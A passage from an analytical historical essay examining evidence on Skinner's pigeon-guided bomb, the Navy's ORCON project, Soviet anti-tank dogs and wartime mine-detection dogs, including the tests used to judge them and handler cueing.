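These delays are invented, and Skinner does not report the real ones, but they show why the simulator could not settle whether the Pelican would hunt. It disproved the claim that a pigeon's signal would make any such machine hunt, but Skinner's group had built it from the little they knew about the Pelican. The MIT specialist worked with people who knew the Pelican's controls, but if the measurements were sound, his equations did not describe the pigeons.

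Skinner does not discuss another possible reason for the strange data. The simulator's targets moved in set patterns, so a bird that had learned the rhythm could begin to move before the target turned back. Its lag would then look smaller than equations based on a simple delay would allow. The bird would lose that advantage when tracking a ship that turned unexpectedly.

When Skinner complained that "reality was no match for mathematics", he was referring to a simulator. A better test would have connected the three-bird unit to the Pelican's actual controls, first on a bench and then in a falling bomb. Nobody later ran the falling-bomb test, and no bird ever steered a real missile.

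### A live bird in front of the committee

Skinner's group had brought a pigeon to the hearing in a small black box with a translucent window. A slide projector cast a picture of the New Jersey target onto the window, and each scientist was to watch through a narrow tube. There was no time for that, so the committee asked the group to take the lid off. The light made the target barely visible, and strangers looked down at a bird that had already spent 35 hours in its harness. According to Skinner, the pigeon pecked steadily at the moving image. It stopped at once when a scientist blocked the projector's beam and resumed within a fraction of a second when the picture came back.

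Blocking the beam was a good experiment because it showed that the bird was responding to the picture and not pecking out of habit. But as Skinner describes the box, the pecks did not steer anything. The demonstration therefore could not show whether late corrections would make a bomb hunt, or swing back and forth across its course, which was the objection the committee had just heard.

The live demonstration also reminded the scientists that the device relied on pigeons. Skinner thought people could discuss phase lag without dwelling on the pigeon, but that seeing one at work showed them "how utterly fantastic our proposal was". He recalls restrained merriment, and knew the case was lost. On the way out, Arthur Hyde, the General Mills vice-president who had closed the presentation, advised him to go and get drunk. Film had served the project better, and Schultz-Figueroa describes how the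 surviving promotional film surrounds the birds with up-to-date equipment and makes them look like reliable tools.

### Ridicule and the other grounds for refusal

Skinner believed the basic difficulty was convincing physical scientists that anyone could control a pigeon's behaviour well enough. NIST largely agrees, and adds that everyone who saw the system accepted that it worked. Skinner's own account, however, includes a specialist who predicted that the system would lose the target.

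Ridicule is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the OSRD knew in June 1943 that it was paying for pigeons and refused to extend the contract before the committee looked into the box. An answer on History Stack Exchange also quotes Hugh Spencer of the OSRD's Division 5, who had decided before the demonstration that the results were "not of sufficient promise" to justify further support. The same answer mentions doubts about slow progress and overspending. A forum is a weak source for this quotation. The obvious place to look for the official side is the National Defense Research Committee's *Guided missiles and techniques* (1946), Division 5's 380-page summary report, which lists Spencer first among its contributors.

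Secrecy clearly damaged the project, because the people who collected the first set of data did not know what signal the Pelican needed, while the officials who judged the data did. MIT Technology Review reports that some of the scientists thought it would be too difficult to tune the link between the pecking and the steering. According to Scientific American, Skinner's own team had to work far more on turning pecks into course corrections than on making the birds reliable.

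Pigeon guidance and the Pelican glider were both untried, so if a bomb had missed in a flight test, the engineers might not have known which was at fault. The pigeons also had rivals. Engineers had already tried a television camera in the nose, but it suffered from interference. According to History Stack Exchange, tests of television and radar versions began in December 1942. The radar version homed on echoes from a beam sent out by the aircraft that dropped it, so it needed an aircraft with a suitable radar. It hit a training target with two of four real bombs, though so few drops are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

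The Bureau of Standards' glide bomb was used in combat as the Bat, which carried its own radar transmitter. Radar could find a ship at night or through cloud, when a pigeon would have seen nothing. An enemy could jam radar, and echoes from the ground confused it over land. The pigeons had neither weakness, but the second mattered little in attacks on ships at sea. MIT Technology Review dates the start of the Bat's tests to May 1944, some months after the hearing, so the committee could only have judged both systems on their promise. The laboratory at MIT had already spent years working on radar.

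A committee with no prejudice against pigeons could reasonably have refused to pay for production on this evidence. Hyde was offering to start production within 30 days, without a flight test. Ridicule better explains why, in Skinner's account, nobody proposed the much cheaper step of trying the birds on the Pelican's real controls. The specialists at MIT could have told the committee whether that test was practical, and the test would have shown whether the phase-lag objection was right.

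### ORCON

After the war, the discovery of Germany's progress with guided missiles revived interest in homing systems. Franklin Taylor, a psychologist at the Naval Research Laboratory, heard about the pigeons and showed Skinner's film to officials until it wore out. The Navy took up the work in 1948 as ORCON, short for "organic control".

Taylor's engineers replaced the air valves with an electrical system. They coated a glass plate with a thin conductive film and fitted a gold electrode to the tip of the bird's beak. When the beak touched the glass, it completed a circuit that measured how far the peck was from the centre, horizontally and vertically. Each contact gave a position immediately, without the puffs of air that Skinner's group had to smooth.

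Naval Research Reviews describes the first trainer, in which a square of metal moved back and forth in front of the bird at up to five inches per second, for as long as 80 seconds. The pigeons pecked about four times a second, and 80 to 90 percent of their pecks landed on the target or within a quarter of an inch of it. The laboratory also made the kind of measurement that the 1944 committee had needed from a source it trusted. It put the highest frequency a bird could usefully follow at 7 radians per second, or about 1.1 swings per second, and judged this adequate for a missile's servo.

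For the second trainer, a jet made diving runs at a destroyer and a freighter while a camera filmed them. A motor-driven mirror reflected the film onto the conducting glass, and the bird's pecks controlled the mirror. The experimenters added a constant drift to imitate the ship's motion, so the image slid away if the bird stopped pecking. In the first series, successful pecks drove the image outwards, and a peck at the rim earned food immediately. This taught the birds to work hardest when a target was escaping. In the film series, the birds had to bring the image to the centre, as they would in a missile. A run succeeded only if the bird caught the drifting target and tracked it for the full 30 seconds.

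| What the birds saw | Runs | Success, all birds | Best four birds | Other four birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide of a distant ship | 96 | 57% | 79% | not given |
| Slides of near and distant ships | not given | over 60% | not given | not given |
| Film of a dive at a destroyer | 104 | 58% | 80% | 35% |
| Varied ships, backgrounds and angles | not given | 31% | 41% | 22% |

The often-repeated figure of 55.3 percent belongs to the first row. The article prints it beside a count of 55 successes in 96 runs, which is 57.3 percent, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Sources also disagree about speed. *Project Orcon* reprints a magazine report that gives about 400 miles per hour, and an answer on History Stack Exchange criticizes the Navy for testing at an already outdated speed. But *Naval Research Reviews* reports that in well over half of the runs in the first series, the birds pecked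 fast enough to steer a missile at 300 yards per second, or 614 miles per hour. Skinner likewise describes a simulated approach at 600 miles per hour.

In the close-up slides, the ship was nearly as wide as the screen. The birds had no particular spot to aim for and pecked all over the image, which made the simulated missile swing about. Most of these runs still succeeded.

The last row is the most informative because it comes closest to testing generalization. The success rate fell by nearly half when the experimenters varied the ships, the backgrounds and the direction of approach. Switching from a destroyer to a freighter did not hurt the birds' performance, but changing the view of the same destroyer did. They may have learned to peck at something like a long shape on a plain background, which would describe either ship from the side but not a ship seen from the bow. The published results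 cannot confirm this, but they do show that the birds had not learned to recognize a destroyer from every direction, which matters because a missile cannot always approach from a chosen angle.

Skinner argued that three or seven birds together would be about as reliable as the other parts of a guided missile. The arithmetic supports him for the four best birds on the familiar film. If each succeeds on 80 percent of runs and they fail independently, at least two of three would succeed on 90 percent of runs, and at least four of seven on 97 percent. With the varied views, the average bird succeeded on 31 percent of runs, and by the same calculation at least two of three would succeed on only 23 percent. A vote taken moment by moment could do better if the birds merely lapsed at different times, but it could not help much if none of them recognized the ship.

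### Why the Navy gave up

Naval Research Reviews says the experimenters were satisfied that pigeons could guide a fast missile when the target stood out well from its background. But in combat, clouds, waves and shadows would confuse the birds in ways nobody could predict or control. The system could see no farther than any other optical device, and it was useless at night. After nearly three years of building and testing equipment, the laboratory abandoned it. MIT Technology Review dates the cancellation to 1953 and attributes it to the growing reliability of electronic guidance.

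The Navy's reasons are more specific than those Skinner reports from 1944, and they rest on recorded failures. Taylor's group measured the birds' performance as it would a human operator's and still could not recommend them. But *Naval Research Reviews* admits that the Navy "never had quite enough faith in the pigeons" to put them in a missile, so the programme ended without that test, which both sides had also lacked in 1944. The Navy went on to use the conducting glass in radar displays, where a human operator reported an aircraft's position by touching its image with an electrical probe.

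### Pigeons on a production line

A drug company later turned down trained pigeons for a task with few of these difficulties. Electronics World's *Animal Guidance Systems* (1971) describes how Thom Verhave, a psychologist at the company, trained pigeons to inspect gelatin capsules. The company made about 20 million a day, and sorting out the defective ones was expensive. A belt carried capsules past a window, about one in ten of them defective. The bird earned food for the right number of pecks and got 30 seconds of darkness for a miss or a false alarm.

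The magazine calls the results excellent but gives no error rates. It is also not a careful source on pigeons in war. It attributes the end of Skinner's project to the atomic bomb, but the project ended more than a year before the first atomic test. Still, the inspection task was much easier to check than a bomb's flight. The capsules stayed in the same light at the same distance, a false alarm wasted only a capsule, and the company could have had people re-inspect any number of capsules.

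The company still declined because it feared bad publicity. According to Electronics World, it worried that people would imagine birds scratching about in a heap of capsules and fouling them. The committee that refused Skinner's system could at least point to an unanswered question about the steering. The company objected to how the pigeons would look to customers, and a lower error rate would not have removed that objection.

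## Soviet anti-tank dogs: what the records support

Unlike pigeon-guided bombs, dogs loaded with explosives were used in combat. The Red Army began sending them against German tanks in 1941. The surviving records provide only weak support for two claims about the dogs. One, from popular histories, is that some dogs blew up Soviet tanks instead, because they had learned to follow the smell of diesel. The other, from Russian accounts, is that the dogs took out more than 300 German tanks. The records do show other ways the dogs failed.

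Trainers kept the dogs hungry and fed them only under tanks or tracked tractors. In battle, each dog wore saddlebags of TNT with a wooden lever sticking up from its back. When the dog crawled under a tank, the hull knocked the lever backwards and set off the charge. *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) calls this training Pavlovian. It was also operant conditioning, since the food rewarded the dogs for going under the vehicles. Soviet military trainers did draw on Pavlov. According to *Interspecies Affection and Military Aims* (Cherkaev and Tipikina, 2018), they followed a 1927 book by Vsevolod Yazykov, who taught them to build new associations on a dog's inborn reflexes.

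### From dropping the charge to dying with it

The Red Army first tried a method that a dog could survive. *Unknown Weapon of the Red Army* (Bezuglov, 2023) describes tests that began in 1934 at Monino airfield near Moscow, using 18 dogs. An aircraft dropped the dogs by parachute, in boxes that opened on landing, within 400 metres of parked aircraft, a railway line or a fuel store. The dogs ran to the target and left a six-kilogram saddle of explosives there within 35 to 40 seconds. When one dog's pack fell off early, she carried it the rest of the way in her teeth. A state commission recommended the method.

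In a widely repeated but less favourable account, the dogs had to release the charge and return to their handlers, and none mastered this in six months of practice. They became confused when the trainers changed the target or its location, and often came back with the charge still attached. Such a failure to generalize would explain why the army switched to a charge that exploded on contact. But Bezuglov reports no such failure and does not mention dogs having to return, and neither he nor Szewczyk cites a document that explains the switch.

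The contact charge simplified the dog's task, since the dog no longer had to release anything or find its way back. It also made a dog that turned back more dangerous, because a knock on the lever could now set off the charge in a Soviet trench.

The dogs did well in later trials. In March 1935, at the Kubinka proving ground, the army used 26 dogs to test 12 devices meant to keep dogs away from its own tanks. Every dog released against a tank with a mesh screen got through, whether the tank was moving or standing. Dogs ran into an electrified fence carrying up to 10,000 volts so fast that the shock came too late to turn them back. In another trial, four dogs ran at two moving tanks that were firing flamethrowers. Three attacked repeatedly, swerving around the flame, and one of them crawled under a tank after being scorched. Bezuglov adds that some dogs kept going with bullet wounds.

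An engineer named Gulik summarized further trials from 1939 and 1940 in a July 1941 report, which Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014) translates. In one live test, a dog destroyed a moving MS-1, a light tank from the 1920s, and the explosion tore off its turret. In all the other trials, which used dummy charges, the dogs dived under a moving tank "without fail". Gulik does not give the number of trials, and even 30 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

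### The first thirty dogs

Russian websites say a mongrel named Irma was the first dog to knock out a German tank, in July 1941, but Szewczyk found no document to support the story. The earliest German account he cites comes from Hans von Luck, an officer in the 7th Panzer Division, and describes an incident in late July or early August. A dog came up to von Luck's men in an abandoned village, wagging its tail. When they tried to stroke it, it crawled under an armoured vehicle and exploded, damaging the vehicle.

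On 30 September, soldiers of the 3rd Panzer Division shot every dog that ran at their armoured carriers. Paul Carell's 1964 history mentions two, but the division's veterans recalled seven. Carell also describes two dogs attacking tanks of the 18th Panzer Division a few days later, just after the crews had switched off their engines. One exploded under the leading tank, but he does not say whether the tank was beyond repair.

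The best-known figures concern a first group of 30 dogs, said to have reached the front in late summer. Supposedly, four exploded near German tanks, six exploded in Soviet trenches, and the Germans shot three and carried them off. These numbers match a handwritten report by a Captain Vinogradsky, dated 16 October 1941. The historian Yuri Veremeev found the report in an archive and put extracts on his website, but he gave no archive reference, so other historians cannot readily check it.

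In the extracts Szewczyk quotes, most of the dogs turned back as soon as their handlers released them and tried to jump into the trenches, causing six accidents. Nine ran about the field, frightened by artillery and mortar fire, and looked for shelter in craters and gullies. Explosions killed three of these, two disappeared, and soldiers shot the other dogs when they tried to return. Vinogradsky thought that four dogs had "probably" exploded near German tanks, but he had no proof of any damage.

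The quoted extracts do not include the total of 30. If it is right and the groups do not overlap, 14 dogs turned back at once. Adding the four returning dogs that soldiers shot gives 18 of the 30, which fits the word "most". Retellings also attribute the failure to training only with stationary tanks that did not fire. This explanation is not in the extracts, and the pre-war trials used moving tanks, though the schools may have taken shortcuts once the war began.

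Other documents show only what commanders intended. Tank Archives' *Tank Dogs in Combat* (2014) translates a 14 October order sending dog companies to four places on the approaches to Moscow. According to the blog, it is doubtful that the dogs fought there, because the Germans had already taken much of the area.

### The smell of diesel

War History Online's *Stalin's kamikaze Canines, Soviets Trained Dogs to Blow up Tanks* repeats the common story that the Soviets trained the dogs with diesel tanks, and that because German tanks mostly ran on petrol, the dogs followed the smell of diesel to Soviet vehicles. The books commonly cited for this story are general guides from 1989 and 2002, not wartime reports. If true, the story would be a clear case of learning a shortcut, much like the tale of the neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

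Tank Archives rejects the story because the MS-1 ran on petrol. It concludes that trainers used obsolete petrol tanks rather than waste new diesel T-34s and KVs. That is plausible, but Gulik names the MS-1 only as the target of the live test and does not say which tanks the dogs were fed under.

Bezuglov's account of the 1935 trials is better evidence. The tanks at Kubinka were T-27s, T-37s, T-26s and BTs, which all had petrol engines then, so the dogs can't have learned to look for diesel tanks. The T-34 did not yet exist. It's harder to rule this out for dogs trained in the rush of 1941, since some of the army's tracked tractors burned diesel.

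A reader of the blog objected that obsolete models still made up most of the Soviet tank fleet in 1941. Tank Archives replied that the MS-1 had not dominated the fleet since the early 1930s. Both points are correct. Most Soviet tanks in 1941 were T-26s and BTs, older models that ran on petrol like the MS-1. A dog trained on petrol tanks would therefore have found the familiar smell on both Soviet and German tanks, and could have attacked Soviet ones even if the diesel story is false.

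There is some evidence that dogs blew up Soviet tanks. General Erhard Raus, who commanded German armour near Moscow in October 1941, wrote that dogs had reportedly fled from German fire and sheltered under Russian tanks, which blew up. He was passing on reports, not describing something he had seen. Operation Big Buzz's *history highlights 3 anti tank dogs* (2012) quotes a German officer from a set of reports prepared in 1949, but one of his sentences matches Raus's memoir almost word for word, so the officer is probably Raus. Raus attributes the dogs' behaviour to fear and does not mention smell.

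The best Soviet evidence is an internal review of dog units in the 3rd Guards Army, written around March 1943. It warns that the dogs endanger friendly armour and forbids their use in joint operations with Soviet tanks. The reviewers clearly did not expect a dog to tell Soviet tanks from enemy ones, but the review does not report any accidents or claim that the dogs preferred Soviet tanks.

Nothing in the known training would have taught a dog to tell German tanks from Soviet ones. Trainers fed the dogs under Soviet tanks, which was the right reward if the army wanted dogs that attacked any tank, but the wrong one if it wanted them to attack only German tanks. Feeding them there could teach them to run under Soviet tanks, even if they learned no shortcut.

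### More than 300 tanks

Szewczyk checked the claim that the dogs had destroyed more than 300 German tanks. His Soviet evidence is mainly medal applications and unit reports from the Defence Ministry archive at Podolsk, many of them previously unpublished. For the German side, he used memoirs, divisional histories, a manual on Soviet mines, wartime newspapers and a report of one division's tank strength. He worked through the reported actions by date, quoted the documents at length, and looked for the other side's account of each fight.

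The official Soviet total is 304 tanks destroyed by dogs, but the partial figures are inconsistent. Russian sources credit the dogs with 192 vehicles in 1941 and 1942 and 48 in 1943, or 240 in all, yet they give a total of only 230 up to the end of May 1944. To reach 304, the dogs would have had to destroy another 74 in the last year of the war, when the army seldom used them.

| Action | Soviet claim for the dogs | Other evidence |
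|---|---|---|
| Kharkov region, 17 May 1942 | 8 tanks and an armoured vehicle | Carell describes dogs exploding under German vehicles, but gives no losses |
| Rostov, 22 July 1942 | 24 tanks | A German unit history mentions dogs among the defences, but no losses to them |
| Stalingrad, 1942 | 42 tanks, the whole unit's total | The unit also had anti-tank rifles, grenades and petrol bombs |
| Kursk, first day, July 1943 | 12 tanks | German records attribute no losses to dogs |

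The Stalingrad total shows one way the dogs' score could be inflated. A medal application for a private named Losev says that he destroyed one tank with his dog and hit a second with a bundle of grenades. Both would count toward the unit's total, and a later reader could easily credit both to dogs. At Kursk, according to the battalion's own chronicle, nobody could inspect the wrecks because they lay on ground the Germans held. Units also sometimes misidentified vehicles. In September 1944, a unit in Poland reported that its last armed dog had destroyed a medium tank, but the Germans there were using assault guns.

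Later writers added errors. In his book on military dogs, Vladimir Shvabsky writes that two handlers destroyed two tanks at Privolnoye in Czechoslovakia on 8 May 1945. Szewczyk found the original report of a fight at Privolnoye in Ukraine on 8 May 1943. Anyone who counted both versions would count four tanks instead of two. Bezuglov takes his figure of more than 300 tanks from Shvabsky's book.

German sources are not neutral either. TIME's wartime item *World War* reported German newspaper claims that the dogs had not destroyed a single Panzer. Raus also knew of no evidence that they had. But von Luck and Carell both describe dogs exploding under German vehicles. Szewczyk suggests that German units may have recorded some of these explosions as ordinary mines, so the lack of German records doesn't prove that the dogs never succeeded.

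Szewczyk makes a strong case that 304 is the number of tanks the dog units claimed, not the number the dogs destroyed. He offers no corrected total and leaves a comparison with German registers of lost vehicles to future research. His examples don't fully support some of his conclusions. He says many of the vehicles were armoured carriers or scout cars, but he can show in only a few cases that a claimed tank was another kind of vehicle. He also says successful attacks typically involved stationary targets. This fits von Luck's vehicle and Carell's tank, but most of the Soviet reports he quotes describe advancing tanks, so accepting his conclusion means doubting those reports.

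Even by the Soviets' own figures, it took an average of 13 dogs to destroy one tank, a success rate of about 8 percent.

### Fear, turning back and the wrong tank

Fear under fire is the best-supported explanation for the failures, because it appears in accounts from both sides. Vinogradsky described dogs hiding from shellfire. Carell described one that turned away when a shot missed it, then ran at the German vehicles again after Soviet soldiers shouted at it. A German war correspondent reported in November 1941 that prisoners had called many of the dogs gun-shy. His article was propaganda, but it is consistent with Vinogradsky's account.

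Soviet scientists studied fearfulness in dogs during the 1930s. Cherkaev and Tipikina describe a 1938 paper by Leonid Krushinsky, who wanted to know why German shepherds and Siberian dogs, neither of which seemed timid, had timid offspring. When he gave the Siberian dogs cocaine to make them more excitable, they became fearful too, revealing a tendency that their usual calm had hidden. Other experiments found that puppies raised with varied experiences were less likely to become timid than those raised in isolation. An army that knew of this research had good reason to test its dogs under stress rather than rely on how they behaved in calm conditions.

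The 1935 trials used real fire, but Bezuglov does not mention artillery or mortars, which Vinogradsky reported had frightened the dogs. Bezuglov says the dogs needed five to six months of training. The army began forming eight dog units around the end of July 1941, each meant to have 504 dogs, for a total of about 4,000. Dogs that fought in early October had therefore had little more than two months of training, unless the schools had trained them before the units were formed.

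The records show that dogs turned back, but not that they did so out of a trained habit. Vinogradsky lists the dogs that returned immediately separately from those that shellfire scattered, which suggests that fear was not the only cause. If some had practised the older method of dropping a charge and coming back, they might have returned out of habit, but no document shows that these dogs had. A dog attached to its handler may also run back to him without any training, especially in a strange and noisy place.

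I know of no wartime record showing that the dogs preferred diesel. The 1943 review does support a simpler version of the wrong-cue explanation, that the dogs treated any tank as a target.

A rehearsal with dummy charges could have distinguished these causes. Trainers could have released some dogs in silence and others during a bombardment at a safe distance. Dogs that turned back only during the bombardment would probably have been frightened, while those that also turned back in silence would have had some other reason. Hiding the handler would have shown whether the sight of him drew the dogs back. To test whether the dogs had learned the wrong cue, trainers could have parked a petrol tank and a diesel tank at equal distances and swapped their positions between runs. Placing two tanks of the same type, one near the handler's trench and one across the field, would have shown whether a dog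 simply took the nearer one.

Such a rehearsal would have needed few dogs. If 14 in 30 dogs turn back at once, as the usual count implies, the chance of ten in a row going forward is about 0.2 percent. The prewar trials could have missed the problem only if their conditions or their dogs were very different from those at the front.

Handlers in the field found a partial remedy, which was to release the dogs at short range. The instructions in the 1943 review were to release a dog when the tank was 50 to 100 metres away. At Kharkov, Sergeant Major Aleksei Zubko's platoon waited until the tanks were within 20 to 40 metres, which gave the dogs less time to take fright and less room to stray but put the men in more danger. Zubko's regiment reported that the platoon lost 15 dogs and eight soldiers, four killed and four missing.

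The review still expressed confidence in the weapon and mostly blamed commanders. It criticised some for using handlers as ordinary riflemen, sending dogs at tanks up to 1,500 metres away, or neglecting training until the dogs lost their habits. It called for each dog to run under a moving vehicle at least twice a week, and said a dog would stay ready for only three to four weeks after sufficient training. Skinner's pigeons still pecked at their old targets after six years, but they only had to remember a picture in a laboratory, whereas the dogs also had to keep running toward a moving tank.

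Szewczyk attributes the decline of the dog units to the army's growing supply of other anti-tank weapons. From October 1943, the army gradually broke up the anti-tank companies and retrained their dogs and handlers to find mines. Some of the dogs reportedly kept their anti-tank habits until the end of the war.

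## Dogs trained to find mines, and how they are tested

The Soviet army's mine dogs have a reputation as inflated as that of its anti-tank dogs. According to a French source, they found as many as 100,000 mines, and one dog found almost 2,000 in three weeks. Evans (2022), in *A Brief History of Mine Detection Dogs*, found little to support either figure. British and American records are more useful because officers in both armies counted some of the mines their dogs missed.

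The Allies turned to dogs after encountering mines in North Africa that contained little or no metal. Metal detectors could not find these mines, and the alternatives were to prod the ground or to wet it and look for signs of digging. According to *In Dogs We Trust?* (Kirk, 2013), a history of British and American research on mine dogs, soldiers hoped dogs would find mines as they find buried bones. But a dog that finds a bone may have smelled the bone or noticed the loose earth above it.

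### American dogs and the electric shock

The US Army ordered the creation of its first mine-dog unit in November 1943. Trainers hid a light electric charge in a trap, which shocked any dog that touched it. According to Waller (1958) in *Dogs and National Defense*, an official Army history, this taught the dog to fear things in the ground and to avoid any object foreign to the terrain. The dog signalled a mine by sitting down one to four paces away.

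A dog could learn this lesson perfectly and still raise constant false alarms, because battlefields are full of shell splinters, which are also foreign to the terrain. The dog had another reason to sit too often, since it was shocked for stepping on a trap but not for sitting in the wrong place.

Dog Law Reporter's *Why Did Mine Dogs Work for the Brits* (2011) retells the historian Michael Lemish's account of a demonstration at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Wooden, plastic and metal mines lay 18 inches apart in a plot about 12 feet square. The dogs missed 20 percent of them and gave false alarms at another 20 percent of spots. The demonstration greatly impressed the reviewing officers, and the War Department authorized training at least 500 dog teams. But if the mines filled the plot, a dog that sat down anywhere would have been within a pace of one, so only a strict scoring rule could have distinguished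 finding mines from sitting at random. More encouragingly, Evans mentions that the dogs also reacted to an area mined eight months earlier.

The 228th Engineer Mine Detection Company shipped out with 100 dogs in May 1944, first to North Africa and then to Italy. The dogs had gone a long time without refresher training when they started work in minefields, and the company suffered substantial casualties. In two tests that September, dogs found 51 and 48 percent of the planted mines, but the Army's engineers required at least 90 percent. Lemish gives about 30 percent, perhaps from other tests. Waller places the September tests in North Africa, but Evans has the company in Italy from June, so the tests may well have taken place there.

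None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms overseas, so nobody can say how much better than chance the dogs were.

Gunfire was also a problem. The company's veterinary officer wrote in January 1945 that dogs under fire were "absolutely worthless as sentries, messengers or mine detectors", and Lemish notes that nobody had trained them to work under fire. Waller says the overseas trials took place under battlefield conditions but does not say whether these included gunfire.

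### British dogs and the meat reward

British trainers used rewards alone. Kirk describes four stages, which took about three months. First, the trainers laid deactivated mines on the ground with a piece of meat on each, and the dog could eat the meat if it sat beside the mine. Then they buried the mines up to their tops and left the meat on them. Next they rubbed the mines with meat and buried them completely, while the handler carried the reward. Finally, they buried mines that had never touched meat. When a dog sat in the wrong place, the handler investigated the spot and did not punish the dog. Trainers later added gunfire and explosions, and scattered shell fragments over the ground.

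The final stage stopped the dogs from relying on the smell of meat. But burying a mine still left freshly dug soil and the digger's scent, so a dog could have used either cue instead of detecting the mine itself.

In an early trial in 1943, three dogs searched a kilometre of road and found nine of ten targets in 32 minutes. A soldier with a metal detector took 22 minutes and found four. The trial helped persuade the army to form four dog platoons. However, with only ten targets, the dogs' result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. The targets had also been buried for only 24 hours, so the digging was still fresh.

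The platoons did much worse in the field. At Carpiquet airfield in Normandy, the dogs missed many mines and the platoon commander lost a foot. In February 1945 a platoon helped to clear a minefield that contained 545 improvised mines, known as picric pots after their explosive, and 333 other mines. The dogs found 112 of the pots and 100 of the other mines.

| Test or clearance | Share of mines found | Source |
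|---|---|---|
| British road trial, 1943 | 90% (9 of 10) | Evans |
| Fort Belvoir demonstration | 80% | Dog Law Reporter |
| US overseas tests, September 1944 | 51% and 48% | Waller |
| British minefield clearance, picric pots, 1945 | 21% (112 of 545) | Evans |
| Same clearance, other mines | 30% (100 of 333) | Evans |

Dog Law Reporter discusses why mine dogs worked for the British and not for the Americans. Herbert Lloyd, the chief British trainer, suspected that the shocks made dogs signal over too wide an area. He may have been right, but the British dogs in that minefield would have failed the American standard by an even larger margin. The difference was the job the dogs were given. The British had decided by then that dogs were not reliable enough for known minefields and were better suited to checking suspect ground and finding the edges of mined areas.

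A dog that misses most mines can still be useful for locating a minefield. If a dog has a 24 percent chance of finding each mine, the overall rate in the 1945 clearance, and passes ten mines, it has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one, provided its misses are independent. One find is enough to warn the engineers. If a railway line has a single mine, the same dog has only a 24 percent chance of finding it. In the Netherlands the dogs searched 155 miles of railway, 73 miles of ground under power cables and 77,000 square yards of other land, and found 29 mines. Evans does not say how many they missed, and the army could not have known about misses on ground that nobody searched again by another method.

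### Explosive, soil or human scent

In 1946 Major R. Cawthorne, a veterinary officer, tested whether trained mine dogs were using their noses. He had the olfactory nerves of four dogs cut and put two others through the operation without the cut. The four got only slightly worse at finding mines. They ignored smells that normally distress a dog, which suggested that the surgery had worked, but they reacted normally to a bitch in season, so Cawthorne could not tell whether they could still smell or were finding mines in some other way.

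Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist with long experience of military research, then directed a larger investigation, with fieldwork from 1951. His team first used a row of four covered pits lined with breezeblock, so the dogs could not rely on signs of digging. The dogs could tell when a pit held an object, whether a mine, a glass dish or a wooden cube, but they did worse with smaller objects. In a later test in a tunnel with electric fans, their performance depended on the direction of the airflow. The effects of object size and airflow both suggested that the dogs were using smell.

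The dogs could also find a lump of breezeblock in a breezeblock pit, a third result that was hard to explain by smell because the lump should have smelled just like the walls. The team wondered whether full and empty pits sounded different, but recordings showed little or no difference, and nobody explained the result.

The team then built two model minefields. In the first, it laid mines in the standard military way and also dug empty dummy holes. The dogs did worse than they had with the pits. In the second, the team stripped the topsoil from the entire field, laid the mines, and replaced and smoothed the soil, so that the ground above a mine looked like the ground everywhere else. The dogs were of no practical use there. These results, together with tests on mines buried for different lengths of time, suggested that the dogs had mainly been reacting to recently disturbed soil.

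The restored field is the best evidence from this period, because the team removed one cue and left the mines in place. Zuckerman's broader conclusion, that dogs could never be useful mine detectors, is weaker. He wanted dogs that would work for any handler, so his team rotated the handlers until success rates collapsed. Of 24 dogs trained in one year, the team discarded seven and killed another that had become savage. Kirk argues that this treatment may have caused much of the inconsistency that Zuckerman blamed on the dogs. The treatment could explain poor performance overall, but it less easily explains why dogs under the same regime could find objects in pits but not in the restored field.

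The researchers also treated their results selectively. They expected deeper mines to be harder to smell, and tested three dogs. Duke, a Labrador, did worse with depth. Frank, another Labrador, did equally well at every depth, and Slam, an Alsatian, did better with deeper mines. Every repeat of the test showed the same pattern. The researchers described Frank and Slam as "nonchalant" and accepted Duke's result as normal.

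Joseph Rhine, who studied extrasensory perception, led an American investigation at about the same time. He buried mines in trenches on a Californian beach, packed and raked the sand, and ran the trials when shallow seawater covered it. Participants stayed away while the mines were buried, and a separate observer recorded the results. The dogs started well, but their scores fell below chance. Rhine thought this pattern was typical of extrasensory perception. A simpler explanation is that he had removed most of the cues the dogs could use, and that the good early scores came from luck or from a cue he had overlooked. He never tested the handlers without their dogs, because he feared that competing with the animals would upset them. The Army stopped funding the work in 1953.

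According to Evans, an American study in 1974 proposed that dogs respond to a mixture of cues, including human scent and disturbed earth. That would explain why the dogs missed few mines in tests but gave frequent false alarms. Evans says researchers still have not settled whether dogs use scent alone. In *(In)tangible Teamwork*, a study of people who work with explosives dogs, Paul (2024) repeatedly heard handlers wonder what the dog smells.

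### What the handler expects

Wartime instructors warned that a mine dog could "stop working without appearing to", and that only its own handler would notice. The British army enforced a rule of one man to one dog, and treated even petting another man's mine dog as a serious offence. But a handler who knows a dog well enough to notice when it stops working may also cue it unintentionally, as questioners did with the horse Clever Hans.

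Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes*, tested this with 18 teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four rooms of a church twice. The experimenters told the handlers that the rooms might contain their target scents and that red paper marked the scent's location in some rooms. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. One room had only the paper, and another had only hidden sausages and tennis balls to tempt the dogs. A third had the paper and the decoys in the same place, and the fourth had neither.

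The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches had none. Rooms with paper did not have more alerts on average, but the alerts there tended to be at the paper. The handlers' beliefs affected where the alerts occurred more than the food and toys did.

The experiment does not show whether the dogs were responding to their handlers or the handlers were calling alerts that the dogs had not given. Lit and her colleagues accept that either is possible. Either would give a deminer the wrong answer, but a trainer would need to correct the dog in the first case and the handler in the second. The building contained no target scent, so the experiment also could not measure how often the teams would have detected one.

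The strongest objection is that the experimenters misled the handlers. A handler who believes that a scent is present has good reason to keep searching and to accept a doubtful sign as an alert, so the results probably overstate how often false alarms occur in ordinary work. But handlers also have expectations in ordinary work, for instance at the edge of a known minefield.

The remedy is a double-blind test, in which neither the handler nor anyone else at the test field knows where the mines are. Afterwards, someone compares the marked spots with the burial plan. Keeping the plan from the handler alone is not enough, because an examiner who knows it may slow down or stare as the dog nears a mine. Handlers in a double-blind test will still have hunches, but these will match the mines' locations only by chance, so they cannot improve a team's detection rate much without also adding false alarms,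 which the examiner counts. Some plots should contain no mines, because handlers who know there is always something to find may keep searching until the dog sits.

### Accrediting a dog and its handler

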